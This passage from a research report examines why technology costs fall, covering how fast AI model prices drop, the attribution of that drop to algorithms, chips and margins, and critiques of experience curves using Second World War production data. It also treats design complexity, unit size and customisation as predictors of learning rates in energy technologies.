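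This doesn't explain the whole gap. When Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability, k was still between 0.46 and 0.84. Zhu used levels that several models had already reached by January 2025, and the price per token does not reflect changes in how many tokens a task needs. Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task fell, but had suitable data for only 14 of the 87 models behind the 13-fold estimate, so this result does not contradict that estimate.

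### Why the estimates differ by task

Prices fall fastest for new abilities. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their scores on the science questions and found that costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest group but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. A likely reason is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. This can produce a cheap model soon after a large one reaches a new level. Small models can already perform at the lower levels, so there is less left to save. Epoch AI suspects that models below a certain size can never be good at a wide range of complex tasks, which would eventually slow the fall at higher levels too.

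Tests may also exaggerate the gains. A model can score well because the questions, or similar ones, were in its training data, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to do better on tests than in other work. Zhu found signs of this contamination in six of the tests used to measure ability. Removing those tests barely changed the models' ranking but lowered k from 0.51 to 0.34, and from 0.89 to 0.38 in another version of the calculation.

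The price of a fixed ability also differs from the price of the best model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer. On the science questions, roughly half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending. However, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the length of the tasks AI could complete grew just as fast when it capped AI's cost at a fixed fraction of the cost of paying a person to do the same task. Rising costs may therefore mean that people are giving AI larger tasks.

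### Algorithms, chips and profit margins

The price of AI can fall because programs need less computing, because computing gets cheaper, or because sellers accept less profit. Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to separate these causes. Many companies can sell access to the same open model, so competition should leave little room for profit, and a fall in the model's price should mostly reflect lower costs.

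For the science questions, the cost at a given score fell 5.3-fold a year among all models and 4.6-fold among open ones. The ratio, about 1.2, is a rough estimate of the effect of thinner margins. Gundlach and colleagues take chips to be getting 30% cheaper each year, which is a factor of 1.4. Dividing 4.6 by 1.4 leaves 3.2 for better algorithms, a category that here includes better training data and distillation. The same steps work for competition mathematics:

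| Cause of the fall | Science questions: yearly factor | Science questions: k | Mathematics: yearly factor | Mathematics: k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 1.17 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4 | 0.36 | 1.4 | 0.36 |
| Thinner margins | 1.2 | 0.14 | 2.5 | 0.91 |
| All three | 5.3 | 1.67 | 11.7 | 2.46 |

Each total is the product of the factors, or the sum of the rates. Algorithms contributed about the same on both tests, and most of the difference between the totals is attributed to margins. This matters for a forecast because margins can't keep shrinking once a seller has given up its profit. If they stopped shrinking, the yearly fall for mathematics would be closer to 5-fold than 12-fold.

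The figure for algorithms is uncertain. Its 90% range for the science questions is 1.5 to 6.8, and the gain disappeared when Gundlach and colleagues included all open models instead of only the best-value ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the estimate for relying on two tests and a small set of open models over a short time, but still gives it half the weight in an average of four measures of AI efficiency.

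### Progress in training

Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed to train a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two measures of this progress, the drop in computing needed for a given ability and the gain in ability from a given amount of computing. Most published rates use the first measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the computing required to recognise objects in photographs halves every nine months (95% range 4 to 25 months), which gives a k of 0.92.

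*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient in a decade (k = 1.0). The paper's experiments show that the gain depends heavily on scale, as Sherry and Thompson had found for ordinary algorithms. For small models, the gain over the decade may be only 20-fold (k = 0.30), less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give.

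Most of the large-scale gain came from two changes. The switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer accounts for 72% of it on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better rule for dividing computing between model size and the amount of training text. This looks more like the long-tailed version of the many-attempts argument, in which a few ideas are worth more than all the others, than a steady accumulation of small fixes. Free copying then matters because researchers published both ideas, and every laboratory could use them.

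Distillation takes copying further by letting a developer reproduce much of what a model can do without having the model itself. But AI's rapid progress doesn't show how much of the speed comes from free copying, because the effort going into AI was growing too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the number of people working at AI laboratories has grown by roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT appeared. This is a continuous growth rate of 0.88 a year, not far below the rate of about 1.2 at which better algorithms were making the models cheaper to run.

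## Does production cause improvement?

Growing sales make it hard to tell why manufactured products become cheaper, just as growing effort does for AI. Ordinary sales records rarely show whether time or production lowers costs, because production nearly always rises over time. Better evidence comes from the Second World War, when production rose sharply and then fell for reasons that had little to do with price.

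### How an experience curve can mislead

Wright's law ties cost to cumulative production, and Moore's law ties it to time. If cumulative production grows at a constant percentage rate, both laws produce the same curve, as Sahal showed. Causation can also run from price to production, because lower prices raise sales.

Suppose the cost of home batteries falls at a rate of 0.10 a year because of advances in chemistry that would have happened regardless of sales. Rising incomes make sales grow at 0.05 a year, and each 1% fall in price raises sales by another 1.5%. Sales then grow at 0.05 + 1.5 × 0.10, or 0.20 a year, and experience grows at the same rate.

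| Year | Price of a battery | Batteries built so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 10,000 |
| 3.5 | $707 | 20,000 |
| 6.9 | $500 | 40,000 |
| 10.4 | $354 | 80,000 |

The price falls by 29% every time experience doubles, so an analyst who plotted these figures would get a perfect experience curve with a learning rate of 29%, even though production did nothing to lower the cost. If a government trusted the curve and paid to double experience within a year, it would expect the price to drop by 29%, but the price would drop by about 10%, the same as without the extra orders.

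William Nordhaus, the economist who tracked the price of light, made this criticism in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014). Let a be the rate at which cost falls for reasons unrelated to experience, and b the true exponent in Wright's law. Let z be the rate at which sales would grow if the price stood still, and ε the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. The improvement rate k and the growth of experience g then depend on each other:

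k = a + bg

g = z + εk

An experience curve measures k/g, the fall in cost relative to the growth of experience. Solving the two equations gives

measured exponent = (a + bz) / (z + εa)

The measured exponent equals the true exponent b only when a is zero, meaning that nothing except experience lowers the cost. Otherwise it is usually too high. In an earlier summary of the argument, Nordhaus (2011) gives the example of an industry with a = 0.01, z = 0.04 and ε = 1. If experience has no effect, the measured exponent is still 0.2, which is a learning rate of 13%. If the true exponent is 0.25 (a learning rate of 16%), the measured exponent is 0.4 (24%), which overstates the learning rate by half.

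Including both time and experience in a regression rarely separates their effects, because experience is a running total of output and so grows very smoothly. In Lafond and colleagues' study of 51 products, the growth of yearly aluminium output typically differed from its average by about 26 percentage points, but the growth of experience differed by only 4. When experience rises so nearly in step with time, small accidents in the data determine which of the two the improvement is attributed to.

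Nordhaus found this instability in American data. Without a time trend, experience curves gave a plausible exponent (between 0 and 0.5) for only four of 34 broad industry groups. Adding a time trend changed the exponents so much that they had almost no correlation with the original ones (0.009). For private non-farm business as a whole, the exponent rose from 0.28 to 2.15, which would mean that costs fall by 77% whenever cumulative output doubles. These industry groups mix thousands of products, so they are a poor test of Wright's law for any one product, but they do show that adding a time trend to an ordinary sales record can make the estimate worse.

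The error matters most in energy models used to choose between technologies. If the learning rate for solar panels is set too high, the model will overestimate how much each panel bought today lowers the price of later ones. Plans based on the model will then involve buying too many panels too early.

### Forecasting contests

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) also compared how well the two laws forecast, using 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, ranging from chemicals and transistors to beer. The researchers used hindcasting: they fitted each law to the data available by some past year and compared its forecasts with what happened next.

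The comparison included six laws. Two were Moore's law and Wright's law. A third, proposed by Goddard, used yearly output, which would be the right choice if only the scale of production mattered. The other three were Wright's law with a one-year delay, a law combining experience and yearly output, and a law combining experience and time.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind, and the difference was on the edge of statistical significance. The choice of law mattered only about a tenth as much as the choice of technology. Over short periods, forecasts based on yearly output were worse than those based on cumulative production, which suggests that past production matters in some way that the current scale of production does not capture. A model combining cumulative production and time fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues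 left it out of the final comparison. Erratic forecasts are what one would expect if the two influences could not be separated in the data.

The later comparison by Lafond and colleagues used much of the same data. Like Farmer and Lafond, they based each forecast on five yearly changes. The two laws' forecasts were nearly always wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law, which was given the actual figures for later production, was slightly more accurate, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. Lafond and colleagues mention one earlier comparison, from 2008, in which Wright's law was much more accurate, but their own results and those of Nagy and colleagues cover more technologies.

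Under both views, the laws should fit about equally well when production grows smoothly, so these comparisons are weak evidence about cause. Products whose experience grew most unevenly are more informative. The table lists the five most uneven of the 51 products, with the typical yearly change in cost that each law left unexplained, on a logarithmic scale. A smaller number means a better fit.

| Product | Unevenness in the growth of experience | Unexplained by time | Unexplained by experience |
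|---|---|---|---|
| Laser diodes | 0.63 | 0.202 | 0.227 |
| Wind turbines | 0.34 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Magnesium | 0.21 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| Titanium sponge (raw titanium metal) | 0.20 | 0.099 | 0.075 |
| Polystyrene | 0.15 | 0.086 | 0.097 |

Experience fits clearly better than time for titanium, time fits better for laser diodes and polystyrene, and the two fit almost equally well in the other two cases. Five short records can't settle which is the better predictor, but they don't suggest that Wright's law fits better once production becomes irregular.

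Some of the fitted exponents are also hard to believe as measures of learning. The cost of milk fell by 2% a year while experience grew by only 0.7%, so the fitted curve implies that doubling all the milk ever produced would cut its cost by 83%. This is partly because of how Lafond and colleagues estimated the amount of milk produced before the records began. But better feed, breeding and machinery would have lowered the cost of milk even if dairies had produced the same amount every year. The curve doesn't include these causes, so their effects appear as effects of experience.

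Nagy and colleagues said that few technologies in their data ever had a large fall in production, and that such cases would make a better test. American arms production had such a fall in the 1940s.

### Orders that did not depend on price

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) treats American military production in the Second World War as a natural experiment. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, then production levelled off and fell in 1945. The military bought what its commanders needed, so lower prices did not lead it to buy more. A review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". In 1940 price was one of 12 official criteria for placing contracts, but by March 1942 there were only three criteria, with speed of delivery first and price no longer included.

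Wartime demand weakens both objections to ordinary experience curves. Orders depended on the war much more than on price, which limits reverse causality. They also rose and fell sharply, so experience grew much faster in some months than in others, which helps separate its effect from that of time. If costs fall faster in the months when experience grows faster, that is evidence of a learning effect. Any fall that remains when experience is barely growing must come from something else.

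Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, and output peaked at 400 vehicles a month that September. Output dropped sharply by the following spring and never returned to its peak. Ford had built 3,773 vehicles by June 1945, according to the study's online appendix (2021). The hours of labour per vehicle kept falling more or less continuously, even when output dropped. If large monthly output had made Ford efficient, the hours should have risen again. The hours form a nearly straight line when plotted against experience on logarithmic scales. But they also fell with time, so a single vehicle can't show whether experience or time explains the fall.

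Lafond and colleagues assembled three much larger sets of data:

- The first contains 152 monthly records of the labour needed per unit. Of these, 124 cover aircraft, mostly by plant, 5 cover types of ship, and 23 come from Ford's archives, including the jeep and the M-20.
- The second covers 523 military products of all kinds, with one unit cost from early in the war and one from late in it. Greenwald found these costs in a formerly secret handbook in the US National Archives, and the researchers matched them with monthly production figures.
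- The third consists of monthly indexes of the prices the War Department paid under its contracts, divided by branch.

The researchers also had to estimate how much experience makers had before the war. American firms built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and roughly 300,000 during it, so the researchers credited each model with prior experience equal to a fifth of its wartime output. For the P-61 fighter, of which 680 were built, they calculated experience as if makers had already built 136. Without such a correction, experience would seem to multiply many times over in the first few months of production.

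They then fitted a simple equation to each set of data:

change in log cost = −a − b × change in log experience + error

As before, b measures the effect of experience and a measures progress that comes with time. The table converts the monthly estimates into yearly improvement rates and learning rates.

| Data | k during the war | Learning rate if time is ignored | Learning rate if time is included | Share of the fall attributed to time |
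|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 records | 0.79 | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Cost per unit, 523 products | 0.10 | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches | 0.10 | 12% | 7% | 54% |

The version published in 2022, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, concludes that experience and time contributed roughly equally. The middle columns also support Nordhaus, since ignoring time nearly doubles the apparent effect of experience in the two datasets that cover the whole cost and not just labour.

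Labour per unit fell about eight times as fast as cost. Most of the labour records come from the aircraft industry, which was changing unusually quickly, and new machines can save labour without saving as much money. The rates for the 523 products are therefore a better guide to how the war affected manufactured goods in general. A k of 0.10 is no higher than the peacetime rate for solar modules, even though experience with these products was growing by about 7% a month.

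### How firm the wartime result is

When Lafond and colleagues varied their assumptions about prior experience, time often accounted for a larger share of the improvement, though never more than about 70% without implausible figures. Accounting for inflation in material prices changed the result little. The contract prices are the weakest of the three data sets. When the researchers allowed each branch to have its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the margin of error was wide enough to include the original estimate.

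The share of the fall in costs attributed to time also doesn't measure how much costs would have fallen if the factories had simply waited. It covers everything that lowered costs regardless of how many units of a particular product factories had made, and during a war that includes a great deal of deliberate effort. Governments paid for research, built new plants and spread good methods from one firm to another. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly data on research. They also cite a 1993 study of manufacturing plants by Bahk and Gort, in which the effect of calendar time vanished or reversed once the researchers accounted for the age of the machinery.

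Costs fell steeply with experience for some products and hardly at all for others. The Quartermaster branch, which bought ordinary goods such as clothing, paid higher prices as the war went on, and the researchers left it out of the combined estimate. Factories had been making clothes in huge quantities for decades, so even large army orders added little to their experience. The price rise is one of the few wartime observations about goods that were already cheap. It fits the idea that extra production lowers costs less for a mature product, though wartime inflation may also explain it.

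### Aircraft plants under pressure

In *Learning by Necessity* (2023), Ethan Ilzetzki doubts that a plant's wartime orders were independent of its efficiency. The military tried to give contracts to the plants it thought could deliver fastest, so a plant with rising productivity would receive more orders and accumulate more experience. The paper reports that conventional learning-curve estimates for aircraft show clear signs of this reverse causality. The objection applies to most of the 152 labour records but less to the 523 products, because most of the product figures aren't for single plants.

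Ilzetzki addressed this problem by using changes in military strategy. When the military wanted more bombers, it ordered more from every bomber plant, efficient or not. For each production line, Ilzetzki used the output of all the other plants making the same broad type of aircraft to isolate the part of its demand that came from the war. The data cover 61 plants and 83 models. Productivity here means aircraft produced per unit of labour and machinery, with a correction for running the machines longer. The labour figures include work done by subcontractors.

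For each 1% increase in demand, the average plant's productivity rose by about a third of a percent. If the same ratio held for large increases, doubling demand would raise productivity by about 26%. The productivity gain over the year following an increase in demand was 60% to 100% larger at plants that were already running close to capacity at the start of the war than at other plants.

The difference between plants suggests a cause other than practice. A plant with idle machines can meet a large order by running them longer, while a plant already working around the clock has to find a better way to build aircraft. Busy plants switched from building aircraft almost by hand to using standardised parts and production lines. They moved about 10% of their working hours to outside suppliers within six months of a rise in demand, and kept absenteeism lower than it would otherwise have been. Ilzetzki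 thinks managers made these changes because they had no other way to meet their orders.

This is good evidence that demand can cause improvement, but it only partly supports Wright's law. Under Wright's law, two plants with the same experience and the same new orders should improve equally, whether or not they have spare machines. Much of the gain also came from replacing craft methods with mass production, a one-time change that a factory already making batteries by the million can't repeat.

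Evidence from the building of Liberty ships casts further doubt on experience as the cause. American shipyards built thousands of these standard cargo vessels, and in a 1965 study Rapping attributed the large fall in labour per ship to learning. Peter Thompson later collected better data on the yards' equipment. According to Lafond and colleagues, Thompson found that earlier work had greatly overestimated learning, and that most of the gain in labour productivity came from more machinery and other capital.

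Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 plant in Seattle stopped rising when Boeing cut production back. The plant was still gaining experience and time was still passing, so the pause fits neither law well. Ilzetzki's account, in which improvement depends on pressure to produce more, fits better. But Ford's hours per M-20 vehicle kept falling after output dropped, and Lafond and colleagues say that Mishina's finding doesn't generalise to their data.

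American industry as a whole did not become more productive as it got better at making weapons. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* estimates that manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital fell by 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944, a total loss of more than a tenth. This can happen even while individual products become much cheaper to make, if factories lose a lot of efficiency when they switch to those products. For instance, a car factory that starts making aircraft engines gives up work it has practised for decades for work it has yet to learn, so its costs are highest at the start.

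### Improvement before the first sale

Technologies can improve without being produced commercially. In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, Funk and Magee (2015) examine 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly before any commercial production. They attribute the gains to deliberate research and development, and identify three ways it worked.

A research team can create new materials, change the process, or make features smaller using prototypes, without a factory or a customer. A battery laboratory, for example, might find an electrode material that holds more charge, or change the temperature at which it coats the electrode. Chip makers make features smaller when they shrink transistors. These examples are not from the study.

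These technologies improved rapidly without commercial production, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Wright's law. But production could still help. Funk and Magee selected technologies that had improved without sales, so we can't tell from their 13 cases how many others stalled for lack of sales. The prospect of sales may also have attracted funding for the research. And all the progress they describe came before the products were on the market, and so before they were cheap. Problems with high-volume production, such as faulty units and wasted material, appear only when a factory is running, and prototypes may give little practice in solving them.

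### What faster production can buy

We can use the wartime estimates to work out roughly how much a large increase in production might lower prices. Suppose the price of a home battery is falling at k = 0.10 and experience is growing by 30% a year. A government then raises production to three times what it would have been in each year of the coming decade. By the end, makers have built nearly three times as many batteries in total as they would have otherwise. The effect on price depends on how much of the existing price decline comes from experience.

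| Source of the fall in price | Price after ten years, normal production | Price after ten years, tripled production | Progress gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | $368 | $368 | None |
| Half time, half experience | $368 | $301 | 2 years |
| Experience alone | $368 | $247 | 4 years |

The middle row is closest to the wartime average. Tripling production for a decade would make batteries 18% cheaper than they would otherwise have been, putting them two years ahead of schedule. This could still be a good investment if people will buy hundreds of millions of batteries. But the price reduction is much smaller than an ordinary experience curve would suggest, because such a curve uses the assumption in the bottom row.

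Raising production is even less effective when the aim is to save a lot of time. To fit a decade's normal progress into one year, battery makers would have to raise total experience about 14-fold in that year if all progress came from experience. If only half did, they would need an increase of about 146-fold, because the part that comes with time would contribute only one year's worth. No market could absorb that many batteries, and engineers would have no time to learn from one batch before the next left the factory. A forecaster who expects a tenfold speed-up must therefore explain what would accelerate the half that doesn't come from experience, which in the wartime data includes research, new machinery and advances borrowed from other industries.

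## Why some technologies improve much faster than others

Electric motors have improved at about 3% a year and optical fibre communication at 65%. A newly invented battery has no track record to look up, so a forecaster has to judge its likely pace of improvement from features visible early on, such as how its parts fit together, how big each unit is and how much of the work happens on site.

### A model of trial and error

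McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, treat a technology as a set of parts, each with its own cost. Changing one part forces changes in others. If a battery maker switches to cells of a different shape, for example, the case and the cooling system have to change too. Engineers record such links in a grid called a design structure matrix, which lists the parts that each part affects. In the simplest version of the model, every part affects d parts, counting itself. Improvement then goes as follows:

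1. An inventor picks a part at random.
2. The inventor finds all the parts that a change to it would affect.
3. Each of these parts gets a new cost, drawn at random.
4. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, the inventor keeps the change. Otherwise the old design stays.

Suppose every part of a home battery costs $10, and a redesigned part is equally likely to cost anything from $0 to $100. If the part affects no others, redesigning it has a one in ten chance of lowering the battery's cost. If the change also forces the redesign of a second part, the two new parts must cost less than $20 together. The possible pairs of costs form a square with sides of 100 and an area of 10,000. The pairs that add up to less than 20 form a triangle in one corner with an area of 200, so the chance of lowering the battery's cost is 2%.

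| Parts that must change together (d) | Chance that a trial lowers the cost | Average saving when it does | Average saving per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $5.00 | 50 cents |
| 2 | 2% | $6.67 | 13 cents |
| 3 | 0.45% | $7.50 | 3 cents |
| 4 | 0.11% | $8.00 | Less than 1 cent |

Each success also makes the next one harder, especially when d is large. Once every part costs $5, the chance for a single part has fallen by half, to 5%, but the chance for a group of three has fallen to an eighth of what it was. In the long run, cost falls as a power of the number of trials, m:

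cost = constant × m^(−1/(γd))

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. It is 1 in the example, and higher when cheap versions are rarer. The formula has the same form as Wright's law, with trials in place of units produced. Each time the number of trials doubles, cost falls by 50% if γd is 1, 21% if γd is 3, and 11% if γd is 6. The 21% figure is close to the learning rate of many manufactured products.

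The number of parts affects only how long the technology takes to settle into the long-run pattern, not the exponent. A battery with a thousand nearly independent parts would therefore end up with a higher learning rate than one with ten parts that all affect one another.

In real designs, some parts have more links than others. An inventor can make a part cheaper by redesigning it or another part that affects it. Each redesign changes a group of linked parts, and a part's progress depends mainly on the smallest such group that includes it. The part whose smallest group is largest improves most slowly. As the other parts get cheaper, it makes up more of the total cost and eventually determines how fast the whole technology improves. If there is only one such bottleneck, the cost can stay flat for a long time and then drop sharply after a rare successful redesign. Several equally slow parts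 give a smoother decline because their improvements come at different times. Bottlenecks could explain some of the plateaus in historical records.

The model leaves out a lot of what engineers do. Its inventors try changes at random and learn nothing from failed trials, and the links between parts are fixed, although engineers often make progress by removing links. The model also counts trials rather than years, so a forecaster needs a stand-in for the number of trials. McNerney and colleagues mention total production, research spending and time itself as candidates.

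### Connections and scaling in real technologies

One obvious test is to compare the design structure matrices of many technologies with their rates of improvement. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, found a published matrix for only one technology with a known rate, so they used patents instead. They read 60 patents to find words that usually indicate a conflict between parts or an unwanted side effect, and chose "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome". For instance, a capacitor patent might describe a seal to prevent liquid from leaking onto nearby components.

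They then counted these words in the 100 most-cited patents in each of 27 domains. The counts were highest for aircraft and power transmission, and among the lowest for medical scanners. The correlation between the improvement rate k and the inverse of the count was 0.56, so this rough measure accounts for about 31% of the variation in k. The correlation stayed between 0.41 and 0.81 in 20 random selections of 14 domains. This supports the model, but slow progress could also raise the counts, since inventors in a slowly improving field may write more about what goes wrong.

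Physics limits how far designers can separate the parts of some products. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with high-power machines. Chips process information at very low power, so their designers can isolate components from one another. In a high-power machine, the components have to be matched to pass energy on efficiently, and their waste heat affects their neighbours. Limits on weight and size also push designers to make one component do several jobs.

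*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) adds a second cause of differences in pace, which is how strongly performance responds to a change in size. The model's main result is

k = K × A / d

K is the yearly growth in the number of useful ideas, which Basnet and Magee assume is the same for every technology. A is the percentage by which performance changes when the most important dimension changes by 1%. If the features on a chip shrink by 10%, they work faster and more of them fit into the same space, so computation per unit of volume rises by about 37%, which corresponds to an A of 3. Making an engine 10% larger raises its power per litre by at most 10%, so its A is no more than about 1.

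Chips have improved about seven times as fast as combustion engines. Scaling would account for a factor of about three, which leaves a factor of a little over two for connections between parts. Basnet and Magee acknowledge that comparing two technologies is not a rigorous test, which they say would need reliable scaling factors for at least ten. They also assume that a successful idea changes the key dimension by the same percentage in every technology, but the space in a car limits how large its engine can be.

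### Small units and large plants

A gigawatt of generating capacity can be one large nuclear reactor or 3.3 million solar panels of 300 watts each. The panel makers get far more practice and can try a new design without risking billions of dollars. This suggests that products made in small units should have higher learning rates.

*Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies* (Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan, 2020) compiles published learning rates for 41 technologies. The rates range from −2% for pumped hydroelectric storage, which became more expensive, to 39% for central air conditioners.

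| Group | Technologies | Average learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Products that use energy, such as appliances and vehicles | 18 | 20% |
| Energy storage | 11 | 14% |
| Energy supply | 12 | 10% |
| All | 41 | 16% |

On average, the learning rate was 1.5 percentage points higher for each tenfold reduction in unit size. So a 100-watt appliance would have a learning rate about 10 points higher than a 1,000-megawatt power station. But unit size explains only 22% of the variation. Judging by the margin of error that Sweerts and colleagues give for the average, if the learning rate predicted from unit size is 17%, the actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 34%.

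Most of the small products in the comparison are also appliances and vehicles, while most of the large ones are power stations, so something other than size could explain the gap. Sweerts and colleagues acknowledge that fitting each group separately raises doubts about comparing across them, and that the original studies calculated learning rates in different ways. *Demand technologies show high learning rates*, a chart by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, shows the same pattern but uses the same 41 technologies, so it adds no independent evidence.

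Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, found a somewhat stronger relationship, with unit size accounting for 33% of the variation in learning rates. Their published statistics imply a sample of about 31 energy technologies. To check whether the result came from savings from building larger units, they removed those savings for about 15 technologies and measured how much cost fell with each doubling of the number of units. Unit size again accounted for 33% of the variation.

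Wilson and colleagues also report that cheaper units have fewer component parts and shorter lifetimes. Any of these features could be the cause of faster learning. But if McNerney and colleagues' model is right, having fewer parts would raise the long-run learning rate only if it also meant fewer connections.

Building larger units is sometimes the main way to cut costs. *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology* (Pratama, Gidden and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of building more units from that of building bigger ones. Onshore wind turbines became about 100 times as large, which accounts for 74% of the change in their cost. Each doubling of turbine size cut the cost by 13.5%, while each doubling of the number of turbines cut it by only 4.7%. Building larger turbines also means building fewer of them for the same capacity, so manufacturers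 get less practice.

Coal plants fit the unit-size pattern poorly. They are huge, but Pratama and colleagues estimate that their cost fell by 14% with each doubling of the number built, compared with 22% for solar farms. The cost of nuclear plants built after 1967 rose by 17% with each doubling. The cost of offshore wind rose by 28%, largely because developers had used up the shallow sites near the shore and moved into deeper water. An estimated learning rate can therefore reflect locations and safety rules as much as how well people have learned to make the product.

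### Customisation and work on site

*Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), by Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt, sorts 12 low-carbon technologies by how complex their design is and how much each unit needs customising. Home batteries can be identical, for example, but an electrician has to adapt the wiring to each house. Malhotra and Schmidt argue that these two features help explain why learning rates differ.

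Learning rates quoted in Developments Today's *A new warning for fusion's future economics* show how large the differences can be:

| Technology | Where most of the work happens | Learning rate | Doublings of experience for a tenfold fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | Factory | 23% | 9 |
| Lithium-ion batteries | Factory | 20% | 10 |
| Onshore wind | Factory and site | 12% | 18 |
| Nuclear fission | Mostly the site | 2% | 114 |

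Makers of a successful new product can double their total output nine times, to about 500 times the starting amount, but no industry could double its total output 114 times.

Customisation can also keep experience from spreading. A solar module from a better factory works anywhere, but a builder who has learned to deal with one country's permits and contractors may have to start again in the next. Malhotra and Schmidt warn that complex, customised technologies may improve much more slowly worldwide than their progress in a local niche market suggests. Classifying technologies this way still depends partly on judgement, and they call for more systematic and replicable ways to measure complexity and customisation.

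### Different parts of one product

The costs of different parts of a single product can fall at different rates. One example is an electrolyser plant, which uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Factories mass-produce its core, called the stack. The rest of the cost is for supporting equipment, such as compressors and tanks, and for design, permits and construction. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, use a learning rate of 20% for the stack and 10% for everything else. They based these rates on experience with similar products because the electrolyser industry is too young for reliable measurements.

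Suppose a plant costs $1,000 per kilowatt, of which the stack accounts for $300. After ten doublings of experience at these rates, the stack costs $32 and the rest costs $244. The stack has become nine times cheaper but the whole plant less than four times cheaper, so a forecast based on the stack alone would be much too optimistic. The plant's overall learning rate has also fallen from 13% to 11%, because the parts that improve more slowly now make up a larger share of the cost.

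The result also depends on which production makers learn from. Atouife and Jenkins calculate how much buyers would have to spend on stacks to halve the cost of one type, from $600 to $300 per kilowatt. If its makers learn only from producing that type, of which about 1 gigawatt exists, the total is about $3 billion. If all types share one learning curve, the starting point is 24 gigawatts, so each doubling of cumulative production requires far more new stacks and the total rises to about $60 billion.

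*How quickly can sodium-ion learn?* (2024) reports that, in lithium-ion batteries, learning rates are high for cathodes and cell assembly, intermediate for graphite anodes, and lowest for metal foils. The paper suggests that learning is faster where manufacturing transforms the raw materials more. More processing also means that raw materials are a smaller share of the cost. This pattern is compatible with the finding that complex designs improve slowly, because a product can go through many processing steps without having many connections between its parts. The link between processing and learning is a hypothesis drawn from the components of one kind of battery.

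### The length of a test cycle

If improvement comes from trial and error, its pace should also depend on how long each trial takes. Suppose that halving a battery's cost takes 1,000 trials, one after another. That would take less than three years at one trial a day, but 83 years at one a month. Teams can run trials in parallel, but then they can't use the result of one to plan the next.

Some trials are slow even for a well-funded laboratory. According to the American Nuclear Society's *In transition*, the National Ignition Facility, an American laser-fusion laboratory, needs several days to set up and carry out a single shot intended to ignite its fuel. A company testing a new design for a whole power plant may have to build one, which takes years. IIT Delhi, where Malhotra works, says learning is slow for highly complex technologies partly because engineers can hardly simulate them or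 test them in a laboratory.

No published study seems to measure how long test cycles take across many technologies and compare this with their rates of improvement. Sweerts and colleagues suggest that makers of small, mass-produced goods can introduce new designs and scrap bad ones more quickly, but they measured only unit size. Wilson and colleagues' data on product lifetimes show how soon owners replace a product, not how soon engineers can test a new one. Basnet and Magee's formula has no term for the length of a test.

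The closest measure is probably the count of early patent citations that Benson and Magee used to predict k. It partly reflects how quickly inventors build on one another's work. But it also reflects how important the patents are, and rapid progress might itself cause inventors to cite newer patents.

Test length is hard to separate from the other features because large, complex and customised products also tend to take longer to test. Small products that are slow to test would help isolate its effect. Hybrid maize seeds, for example, are tiny and cheap to reproduce, but a field trial takes a growing season. Hybrid maize yields have risen very slowly, which fits the idea that slow tests hold back improvement, though biological limits could also explain it.

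### How well these features predict the pace

| Feature | Sample | What it predicts | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections between parts, from patent wording | 27 domains | k | 31% |
| Unit size (Sweerts and colleagues) | 41 energy technologies | Learning rate | 22% |
| Unit size (Wilson and colleagues) | About 31 energy technologies | Learning rate | 33% |
| Unit size, without savings from larger units | About 15 energy technologies | Learning rate | 33% |

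These percentages can't be added together, because the features overlap and the studies measure different things. They also overstate how useful the features are, since a feature that explains a third of the variation reduces the typical forecast error by only about 18%. The centrality of the patents that inventors cite reduces it by 40%, but it does little to explain why a technology improves quickly, and nobody can calculate it for an invention that has no patents yet.

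The evidence on unit size and customisation comes entirely from energy technologies, and much of the contrast depends on a few cases, such as solar modules and nuclear plants. Whether the contrast holds for medicines, machine tools or materials is unknown. The evidence on connections covers a wider range of products but depends on how often six words appear.

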